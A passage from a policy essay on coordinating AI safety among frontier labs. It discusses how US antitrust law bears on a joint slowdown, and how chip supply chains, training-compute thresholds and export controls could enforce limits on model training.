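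Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The most common view in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that existing law could handle real safety cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because regulators would then have to consider every other social goal too.

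Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that companies have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses if the companies register a joint research venture, which could protect shared work on testing. A business review letter would help less because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and consumers, not the government, brought the September lawsuit.

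Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 95 per cent of what American companies spent on model access in 2026, by Menlo Ventures' estimates. A slowdown agreed by those three would cover nearly the whole market by that measure, so it would be effective for safety, but it would also be very harmful to competition if safety were a pretext. If ten equal companies shared the market, an agreement among three would be easier to defend in court but would achieve much less. A law requiring all of them to slow down would solve both problems, since obeying a law is not conspiring with rivals. The companies may also jointly ask Congress for such a law without violating the Sherman Act.

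### Chips as a means of enforcement

Chips are the most promising way to hold many developers to a limit. However many companies train models, nearly all of them need accelerators from the same few designers, memory makers and packaging plants. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue in a 2024 paper that compute is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect and measure it, and suppliers can withhold it. Data and ideas are harder to govern because developers can copy them unseen.

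Consider a rule for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. If H100s reach about a third of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the number of chips needed over 90 days is

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 39,000

At 1.4 kilowatts each, these chips would draw about 55 megawatts. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from chip sellers, electricity companies and satellites. An inspector would also find it easier to count chips than to judge whether a model was dangerous. Lifland prefers caps on the computing used for AI research to rules that block models above some level of capability.

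However, a fixed threshold would weaken quickly. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the same model would need about 4,900 H100s after two years and 610 after four. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering it, and the rule would then apply to smaller companies and eventually universities. So limits on computing would work best against the largest and newest models, for a few years at a time.

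Chips are also hard to track once they leave the factory. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 17 training runs of the size above. Chips already installed would remain in use even if suppliers stopped selling. Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on computing cannot make up for a model's release.

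The United States can act alone through its export controls, but a lasting system would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If the system targeted China, China would have strong reasons to build its own supply chain. Huawei still produces far less AI computing power than Nvidia, so for now such a system could limit Chinese developers too. Akimitsu writes that a country controlling a supply-chain step others depend on can cut off supply and see who is buying. Seeing who is buying may be more useful for a safety agreement, because each side wants proof that the other is complying.

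How governments limited compute would also affect concentration. Freezing chip sales would lock in the position of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Capping the size of each training run would take away some of the leaders' advantage from larger budgets, and smaller developers could catch up to the cap. A cap could therefore allow more developers while holding all of them to the same limit.

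Easing chip controls on China would probably add more frontier developers than any other measure, but it would also give up the main means of holding Chinese developers to a limit. The United States could sell the chips on condition that buyers report where the chips are and what they are used for, and cut off buyers who refuse. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule already depends on sellers knowing how much computing power their chips will give Chinese customers, though checking this inside China would require the Chinese government's consent.
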